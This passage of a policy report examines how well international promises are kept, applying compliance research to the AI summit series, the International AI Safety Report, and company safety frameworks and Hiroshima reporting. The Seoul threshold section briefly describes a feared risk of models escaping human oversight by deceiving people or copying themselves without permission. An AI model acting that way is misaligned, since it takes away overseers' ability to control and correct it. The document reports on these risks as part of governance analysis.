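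One rule in the manual comes closer to testing durability. In 2009 the G20 promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term", which coders took to mean five or six years. When later summits repeated the promise, coders accepted slow progress until 2014. After that, a member scored +1 only if it had finished the phase-out or was about to. Coders could treat other long-term promises the same way, but only if leaders repeated them or the group kept following them anyway.

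Vague promises are also easier to keep. All eight members received full marks on four Kananaskis commitments: to promote investment in quantum technology, take actions that support biodiversity, enhance border management and continue working with partners on infrastructure. Governments would probably have done some of each without the summit. The lowest score went to the minerals roadmap, a specific product whose absence was easy to see. Twenty promises from one year cannot establish a general rule, but the contrast raises an older question about what high compliance means.

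### Did the promise ask for anything?

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suspected that many of the international agreements governments kept had required little of them. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement mattered little, because governments kept most agreements even though nobody punished violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.

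An invented example shows why depth matters. A government would spend 100 million euros on testing AI models even if it had promised nothing.

| Promise | Amount promised | Amount spent | Likely score | Extra spending because of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 100 million | 100 million | +1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 120 million | 120 million | +1 | 20 million |
| Deep | 200 million | 160 million | 0 | 60 million |

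The most demanding of the three promises changes the government's behaviour the most, but because the government breaks it, someone who looked only at compliance scores would prefer the other two.

Their second point was about incentives. In simplified form, a government keeps a costly promise if

**chance that others notice a breach × cost they then impose ≥ gain from the breach**

When a promise requires almost nothing, governments gain close to nothing by breaking it and keep it without any monitoring. The deeper the promise, the more they gain by breaking it, so deeper promises need better detection or heavier penalties. Good compliance with shallow agreements therefore does not show that deep ones would work without enforcement. The FATF's reviews and public lists fit this argument, since they raise both the chance of detection and the penalty for being caught.

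The scholars whom Downs, Rocke and Barsoom criticised, chiefly Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that governments rarely break promises deliberately. They blamed most breaches on unclear texts, weak administration or too little time, and thought governments needed help and transparency more than threats. Kokotsis's results give this some support, because the same two governments complied well where an experienced ministry was in charge and badly where a new one was. But governments also choose which ministries to build up, so weak administration can be a sign that they care little.

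Researchers have also debated the depth argument using an IMF rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference arose because governments that already met the conditions were more likely to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed and still found an effect. Together, these studies suggest that agreements can change behaviour, though by less than a simple comparison implies.

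Von Furstenberg and Daniels came closest to measuring the depth of summit promises. They compared the promises with OECD economic forecasts from around the time of each summit, which they used to estimate what would have happened anyway. They could reject the hypothesis that the promises had neither ambition nor effect. Kokotsis and Daniels concluded that the promises were ambitious and compliance was low but positive. No comparable forecasts exist for AI testing or laboratory standards.

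Toronto researchers have tried simpler measures. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, scored ambition separately from compliance, partly by asking whether a promise changed the status quo or only continued earlier work. More recently, Kokotsis, in *G7 France*, found 86 percent compliance with strongly worded energy promises and 81 percent with weakly worded ones. Because a government can commit firmly to something it was already doing, strong wording does not necessarily mean depth, and this result does not necessarily count against the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

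The depth argument is weakest where nobody gains from cheating. Gray (2018) notes in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* that some cooperation problems only require coordination and may need little formal organisation. Once laboratories have agreed on a common test method, none of them benefits from secretly using another, so the agreement can change their practice considerably without penalties. The difficulty returns when compliance is expensive, for instance if a government has to delay a profitable product because of a bad test result.

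### How long international organisations last

Studies of international organisations cover decades, whereas compliance scores track promises for only a year. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) reports that of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Some had dissolved formally, some had ended in war, and others had faded away for lack of money or demand. Political scientists had long assumed that international organisations almost never end.

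To count, an organisation needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared dead organisations with survivors and also used survival analysis, a method that estimates how a feature raises or lowers the risk of ending at a given age. Several features were linked to survival:

- **Membership.** Global organisations lasted better than regional ones.
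- **Breadth.** Organisations with several broad functions lasted better than those with one narrow purpose.
- **Subject.** Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than others, and security organisations more likely.
- **Timing.** Deaths clustered around wars and other upheavals, such as decolonisation.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a broad organisation can shift its activities when one field or region runs into trouble. That explanation is plausible, but the statistics show only that breadth and survival are correlated.

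Counts differ somewhat between datasets. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite a widely used one in which 200 of 534 organisations, or 37 percent, had ended. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that withdraw. However, organisations tend to survive the withdrawal of a dominant regional power, and many such powers later return.

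A figure like 39 percent covers organisations of very different ages, some founded in the nineteenth century and others in 2005, so it does not show the chance that a new one will fail within ten years. If every organisation had a constant 2 percent risk of ending each year, about 18 percent would be gone after ten years and 64 percent after fifty. A fair comparison with summit initiatives therefore requires bodies of the same age.

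### Organisations that exist but do little

An organisation can also continue to exist in name only. Gray classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52 percent were alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress on their goals. Another 38 percent were "zombies", which kept operating but achieved little of what their members intended. The remaining 10 percent were effectively dead, though some still formally existed. Counting zombies as alive would raise the survival share to 90 percent.

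Records of which international bodies survive can mislead. The full membership of the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African countries, went eighteen years without meeting, until 2012, but a standard dataset lists the union as existing the whole time.

Gray's explanation is that organisations did better when their secretariats were free to make policy and could attract talented people, partly because of their location. This differs from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's explanation, though a broad organisation in an attractive city may have both advantages. Gray's study covers only economic organisations with a secretariat, many of them regional, so the 38 percent figure should not be applied to science or standards bodies without further evidence.

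### Bodies without a treaty

Most summit initiatives resemble neither sample. Many better fit the category that Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal called informal intergovernmental organisations in *Organization without Delegation* (2013). In these bodies, such as the G7, governments meet regularly for a shared, explicit purpose but have no treaty and no independent secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal argued that governments choose this form for speed, flexibility and control over information, and prefer treaty organisations when they want to bind themselves for the long term. In a later dataset, they found that informal bodies had multiplied while growth in treaty organisations had levelled off.

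Their argument implies that informal bodies should be worse at keeping long-term promises, but the Missile Technology Control Regime has lasted 39 years as an informal body, although the United States now interprets one of its main rules more loosely.

The share of informal international bodies that survive is hard to calculate. Members can vote to dissolve a treaty organisation, which gives researchers an end date. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that an institution without an organisational structure can only disappear informally, when its rules stop affecting what governments do. The calculated share therefore depends heavily on how many years of inactivity a researcher requires before counting a body as defunct.

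### How far the averages apply to small technical projects

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset leaves out most of the initiatives that came from summits. It excludes bodies without a treaty, such as VAMAS and the satellite committee, and bodies created by existing organisations. An earlier study that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites found that bodies created by existing organisations died at a significantly higher rate than other organisations between 1981 and 1992. GPAI and the energy efficiency partnership IPEEC resemble these bodies because both relied on a larger organisation for their secretariats.

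Small technical projects work on subjects associated with survival, but their narrow purpose is associated with closure, as is dependence on a host organisation for those that have one. Nobody has estimated how these effects combine for projects of this size, so the 61 percent survival rate among treaty organisations is a poor forecast for them. The count of at least two survivors among the eighteen projects of 1982 is also a poor forecast, because the fate of most of the others is unknown.

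Technical organisations often end in peacetime, and governments frequently replace them with new bodies that have similar tasks. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks this happens when members want a restructuring that ordinary reform cannot deliver. The pattern carries over fairly well to summit-level technology groups. IPEEC and its successor, the Energy Efficiency Hub, followed it, and GPAI came close. The end of a technical organisation is therefore weak evidence that governments have abandoned the work.

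In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its own past record, rather than with an average, to tell a temporary lull from stagnation or decline. VAMAS, for example, has held a steering committee meeting every year since 1983, so two missed years would be a clear warning. The check is harder to apply to a body founded in the last few years, because it has almost no past record.

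## The AI summits: declarations, changing hosts and the scientific report

Britain began the AI summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each host chooses the guests and the subject, and no permanent office checks whether governments kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

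| Summit | Main promise | Who endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | An open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI | Dozens of countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
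| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI through voluntary initiatives | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria and Türkiye, which were at Bletchley |

### What governments promised

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments recognised that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies for managing them, which could differ from country to country. They also promised to support international research on frontier AI safety. They did not assign this work to any body, and the only date they set was to meet again in 2024. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China met leading AI companies to discuss testing, according to the chair's statement, *Safety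 Testing* (UK government, 2023).

Britain and South Korea ran the Seoul summit together. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024 and discussed safety, innovation and inclusivity as related priorities, so the agenda had begun to widen before France took over. Ministers met the next day. Compared with Bletchley, their statement adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland, although *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as the same. China was at the meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). AI companies, some of them Chinese, made separate safety commitments.

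The Paris statement was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website gives priority to the public interest and to bridging digital divides, and favours open AI models. Britain and the United States refused to sign, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", while the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in the *Times* that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The final text refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so the organisers evidently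 did not accept every American condition.

The New Delhi declaration brought the United States and Britain back. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including China. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88 just after the summit, so a few presumably joined later. The declaration has seven themes, and under each one governments acknowledge some voluntary initiative, such as a charter on access to AI or a shared collection of testing tools. It sets no deadlines and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety."

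Iran and Israel both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Russia and Ukraine. A declaration that such opponents can all accept probably requires little of any of them, which makes it a shallow agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms.

### What happened to the risk thresholds

The Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds was the most specific of the series. They defined a risk threshold as the point at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

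To use such thresholds together, governments would have to agree on the tests, on which results count as severe and on what a developer must then do. The ministers planned only to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this more firmly, as an agreement to develop shared thresholds.

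The deadline passed in February 2025. RUSI found the leaked Paris draft vague, with no firm commitments and only a passing mention of Bletchley's aims. A year later, the New Delhi declaration did not mention thresholds. Officials may have exchanged proposals in private, but the summits have produced no publicly known shared thresholds.

One likely reason is that the ministers in Seoul set a date for the proposals but did not say who would write them. The Versailles working group and the task force on money laundering both reported on time, and leaders had named each group and given it a date. The country due to host the summit after Seoul also had other priorities. Thresholds are a demanding commitment too, since a government that accepts one may have to act against its own country's most valuable companies.

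Meanwhile, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but the order does not directly mention testing. Other governments cannot adopt a standard that they are not allowed to see, so the order does little to fulfil the promise made in Seoul. AI companies had agreed there to present their own risk frameworks, which for now partly make up for what the ministers left undone.

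### How the series passes from host to host

Because there is no secretariat, the series continues only if a government volunteers. Switzerland's turn came about in these steps:

1. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that the country was interested in hosting.
2. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council, the national government, announced a plan to hold the summit in Geneva and made two departments responsible for it.
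3. In January 2026, after preparing with India, the government confirmed the offer and said it had secured the money. It left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).
4. On 19 February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva summit at a session of leaders in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.
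5. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, to shape the programme.

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that it will cost almost six million Swiss francs and that the government says sponsors will have no influence. Because the host pays for the event from its own budget and outside contributions, governments don't have to negotiate shares of the cost, but there is also no common fund to pay for work between summits.

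Which summit outcomes carry over depends on the next host. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). In their declarations, the governments at Bletchley and the leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) looked forward to the next meeting, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention Geneva.

Outside organisations have tried to provide some of the missing continuity, but they cannot require a host to follow their advice. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, offered regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. People consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) wanted concrete tools that would remain useful after the summit.

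The gap between summits has grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, then sixteen before Geneva. Bigger events take longer to prepare, so the longer gaps don't necessarily mean that governments are losing interest. But more time now passes before leaders meet again and might be asked about their promises.

### From safety to investment and access

The summits' names reflect their change of subject, from the Safety Summit at Bletchley to the Action Summit in Paris and the Impact Summit in New Delhi. President Macron used the Paris summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI and promised heavy investment, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* (CSIS). In New Delhi, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in India within two years.

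The investment figure calls for caution. The two largest pledges Nolan reports are 110 billion dollars over seven years from Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, and 100 billion by 2035 from the Adani Group. Spread evenly, they would bring in only about 50 billion in the first two years. They are also company plans, so other governments cannot hold India to them.

There is a good case for the wider agenda. Only three African countries took part at Bletchley, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to the UN's scientific panel. A government outside those two countries may reasonably care more about whether its hospitals and schools will ever be able to use AI models than about when a model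 is too dangerous to release.

Evidence from the United Nations suggests that many governments want this change, and that it did not come only from hosts advertising their industries. Before the UN held its own AI meeting in July 2026, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) approvingly describes the New Delhi summit as a turn from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

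Access and safety also overlap. In New Delhi, AI companies promised to strengthen the testing of their systems in underrepresented languages, which matters to people who rely on a model in a language its developers hardly tested. Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford professor of technology and development, had already asked in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) that Britain's new AI institute consider what safety means in low-income countries.

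Critics of the change do not all want the same thing. Some think the series dropped AI risks, a subject that no other forum covered. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that child safety, national security and loss of control came up urgently in the corridors at New Delhi but not in the official outcome. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called Paris a "missed opportunity".

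Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, complain about who gets heard at the summits. New Delhi was the first summit open to people without an invitation, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. Yet civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day the heads of large technology companies attended. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo think solidarity and the effects of AI on society were never central, even in 2023, so a return to the Bletchley agenda would not satisfy them.

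The case for access is a better reason to add it to the agenda than to drop another subject. That case would be stronger if the New Delhi summit had delivered more access. The declaration provides no money, and its access initiatives are as voluntary as its few lines on security. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected central oversight and advised countries to build on American technology. Poorer countries were better represented in New Delhi than at Bletchley, but they left without guaranteed access to computing power or advanced models.

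### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report is the summits' most regular product. After Bletchley, the British AI institute hosted a group of expert writers led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI. Their job was to describe what advanced AI could do, what risks it posed and how good the evidence was. Canada and France had wanted this kind of regular assessment from their 2018 AI panel.

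The group published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit and the first full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second full edition followed in 2026 and covers the improvement in many models over the previous year and the heavy investment in AI agents, according to Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published* (2026). RUSI complained that the Paris organisers had relegated discussion of the first edition to a back room, so publishing before the summit did not guarantee the experts much attention from leaders.

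The report has nevertheless had some influence on law. Speakers at an expert discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said that a Californian law on reporting AI incidents draws on it. Others noted that its categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and risks to society as a whole) also appear in Chinese AI law. The speakers were anonymous, and lawmakers could have reached such broad categories independently. But the OECD's definition of an AI system gained its influence in the same way.

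The summit texts do not guarantee that the report will continue. The Seoul ministers resolved to "advance future evidence-based reports" but did not assign money or set how often they should appear, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention the report. As host, Britain presumably pays much of the cost of organising it, as Japan at first did for the Human Frontier Science Program. It is unclear whether other governments have offered to pay a share, or who would organise the report if Britain stopped.

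The summits' scientific report also has a competitor with a firmer mandate. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions and a three-year term, and it reports every year. Bengio, who leads the summit report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Having him in both roles could help the two groups divide the work, or could make it easier for governments to decide that one report is enough. The UN panel covers a much wider field, from the economy to human rights, while the summit report can concentrate on the risks of the most capable systems, and its writers do not have to answer to the whole UN membership.

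*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the American think tank IAPS before the UN panel began work, noted that there had been little public discussion of combining such assessments. It also warned against comparing AI too closely with climate science, because AI's effects are harder to measure and more entangled with national rivalry.

### The Oxford proposals

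In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues, a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, published the most detailed plan for giving the summit series a structure. The group included former summit organisers, researchers from China, Europe and North America, two Google DeepMind employees, and Duncan Snidal, who had earlier studied why governments choose informal bodies. They did not all agree with every recommendation.

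Their starting point was that informality had worked so far. It let prime ministers and presidents shape a summit to suit themselves, so they took part and put pressure on others to promise something. A full secretariat might weaken that interest. It would also need a home that everyone trusted, and the OECD, for example, does not include China. But informality also meant that knowledge could disappear with each host and that the subject followed national priorities. The group looked for a middle course:

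- **Two tracks.** A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies present. A wider group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.
- **A small permanent team.** A few staff would stay from one summit to the next, and the host would add its own people.
- **Hosts chosen early.** Countries in the core group would bid two years ahead, with the honour rotating among regions.
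- **A shared agenda.** The past, present and next hosts would work from a plan covering several years.
- **Meetings between summits.** Ministers and technical experts would check progress on earlier promises.
- **Regular contact** with the United Nations and the network of AI institutes.

The weakest part of the plan is its choice of core group. The suggested criteria include a country's AI abilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers and its regulation. The provisional list has fifteen countries and the EU, but no African or Latin American country. The plan anticipates the objection that a small club of rich countries would decide for everyone else. Switzerland is also missing, although the plan calls for hosts that are both neutral and members of the core group. Under a strict reading, Geneva could not have hosted the 2027 summit.

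Eighteen months later, in July 2026, a smaller group (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They credited the series with growing participation and naming hosts up to 2028, but found that it still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and on agendas set by each host. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings.

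Two of the 2025 ideas have therefore been partly realised. The 2028 host was known about two years ahead, and consecutive hosts now cooperate, since Switzerland prepared its bid with India and says it will work with the United Arab Emirates. The briefing probably caused neither, because a government that volunteers to host has to agree a date with the hosts before and after it anyway. No host has adopted the harder proposals, which would require one government to give up some control and others to pay. The Swiss programme treats opportunities and safe use as two priorities but does not create a separate group to negotiate on advanced AI.

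### Rival forums

When the summit series began, no other forum was devoted to the most capable AI systems. By the summer of 2026, leaders had several places to discuss AI, most of which had something the summits lacked.

The G7 had a stable membership but did not use that continuity for AI safety. Its main AI pledges at Evian in June 2026 concerned children. Governments promised measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material, and they promised chatbots that adapt their language to the user's age. The leaders also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. Their texts left out the Hiroshima process, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, although its reporting framework had been updated only a month earlier.

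The United Nations has the widest membership. Its General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that also admits companies, researchers and campaigners. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states and drew people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw it as the first real chance for governments from the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the scientific panel has three years. That session will come about a month before the Geneva AI summit, and many of the same officials will presumably have to prepare for both.

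China and the United States are also building their own groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will probably be based in Shanghai. It would have a legal basis and a permanent home, which the summits lack. But no Western countries and few African ones signed, and some experts thought it was mostly for show. The American initiative, Pax Silica, has 24 signatories and focuses on supply chains for chips and minerals. It has some funding, with grants of $1 million to $50 million on offer.

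Direct talks between the United States and China have been narrower. American and Chinese experts have met repeatedly in unofficial dialogues, including in Thailand in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). When officials met in July 2026, the Chinese side defended distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's output, as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two governments first cooperated on a specific problem, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download.

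On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He cannot bind governments to this request, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to pursue it. The New York session and the Geneva summit both fall within the year and could take up the work, but neither has a mandate to negotiate a framework.

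## Company promises on AI safety and who checks them

Governments never agreed on the shared risk thresholds they promised in Seoul, so AI companies have set most of the existing limits for themselves. Companies have joined three voluntary international schemes since 2024, but outsiders do not routinely inspect companies under any of them.

| Scheme | Companies | What they promise | Deadline | Who checks |
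|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | A public safety framework | February 2025 | Nobody in particular |
| Hiroshima reporting, since 2025 | 25 reports in the first round, 35 in the second | Answers to a questionnaire | Every year | The OECD, for completeness only |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 at first | Disclosure of risks, a way to shut models down, some outside testing | None | Nobody in particular |

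### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai in China. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government declined to join the ministers' statement at the same summit.

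The commitments have three intended outcomes, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules. Companies should manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it. In practice each company had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it would:

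1. assess a model's risks before and during training and before release;
2. set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
3. choose safeguards that keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. respond if the safeguards were not good enough.

Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported that companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, so it decides when this promise applies. Companies may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

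A company that breaks the commitments faces public criticism but no formal penalty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one revision, the addition of more signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access.

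### Who published a framework

Three of the 16 companies already had a framework when they signed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached.

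Elon Musk's company xAI released only a draft in time and finished it that August. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, apparently published nothing comparable by the deadline.

Nine full scores, one partial score and six failures would give about 59 percent on the University of Toronto's scale for summit promises, well below the G7 governments' long-run average of 78 percent. The comparison is rough because the Toronto average includes many vaguer promises.

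Five companies published within ten days of each other, which is hard to explain without the deadline and is some evidence that the promise had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would presumably have kept their frameworks without Seoul, so for them the promise was shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. A date and a public occasion seem to have been enough to get the other five to publish a document, though that does not show whether the document changed how they build models.

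Companies have since loosened some parts of their frameworks and strengthened others. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind extended its framework that September to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, and made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. In the same revision, it introduced regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

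The provisions on rivals reflect a weakness in promises that each company makes alone. If one company delays a profitable model and the others do not, it bears the whole cost and the public may be no safer. Common thresholds would reduce this problem, which is one reason it matters that the ministers failed to produce them.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the code as voluntary guidance. The code's 11 actions include finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on what a system can do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

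The code had no monitoring at first. In 2024 the G7's digital working group, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to design some, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire, and the OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025. By then, three successive G7 presidencies had worked on the project, and the OECD was hosting it with its own staff.

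The first version of the HAIP reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, from risk assessment and information security to research spending. Companies had to explain, for example, how they test for risks and how they tell users that they are dealing with AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 and surveyed 110 people, mostly researchers, about the scheme. Companies chose how much to write, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models and ten covered both. Eight companies wrote as developers of AI and six as users of other firms' systems.

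These differences make the reports hard to compare, although comparison was one of the scheme's stated purposes. Bogen and colleagues also found it unclear whom the reports were for. Business customers could use them to choose a supplier, researchers to find good practice and officials to draft rules, but each group would need different information. The OECD analysed 20 first-round reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. That finding rests on what the companies wrote about themselves.

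### The second round

The OECD launched a second round on 28 May 2026, using a shorter, more structured version of the questionnaire that separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI. By the end of November, the OECD had published 35 reports from this round, compared with 25 in the first.

The increase is a poor measure of reporting by advanced AI developers, because only a handful of the 35 organisations train leading general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others include the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. Only six of the 16 original Seoul companies appear to have reported in either round. Meta, xAI, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu are not among them. Zhipu is based in China, which is not an eligible jurisdiction.

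At least 15 of the first 25 organisations reported again in the second round. Ten of the 35 second-round reports came from France, which had none in the first round and held the G7 presidency in 2026. Japanese participation was steadier, with nine reports in the first round and eight in the second. French interest may fall once the United States takes over the presidency, as often happens with summit initiatives when the host changes.

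The launch also produced a small test of compliance. The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. Six months later, about 20 of them (36 percent) had a report on the OECD's list. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. The pledge had no deadline, and the OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may still arrive. But the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September as the cut-off for its next analysis, so companies that wanted their reports included had a reason to submit them by then.

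The yearly schedule has slipped too. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic filed their first reports in April 2025, and the OECD published their second reports in October 2026. The wait for the new questionnaire probably explains most of this gap, so the next round will be a better test of whether companies report every year.

### Reporting compared with inspection

The OECD secretariat checks three things in each report: whether the organisation is based in an eligible country, whether it has answered every question and whether the links work. It does not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It can ask for extra information, and it can remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate answers or acting against them, but nobody is responsible for finding out whether an organisation has done either.

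Inspectors visit the laboratories in the OECD's chemicals system, and the FATF rates the countries it reviews, but a company that files a Hiroshima report is neither inspected nor rated. A company gets some good publicity from being listed by the OECD but loses almost nothing by not taking part.

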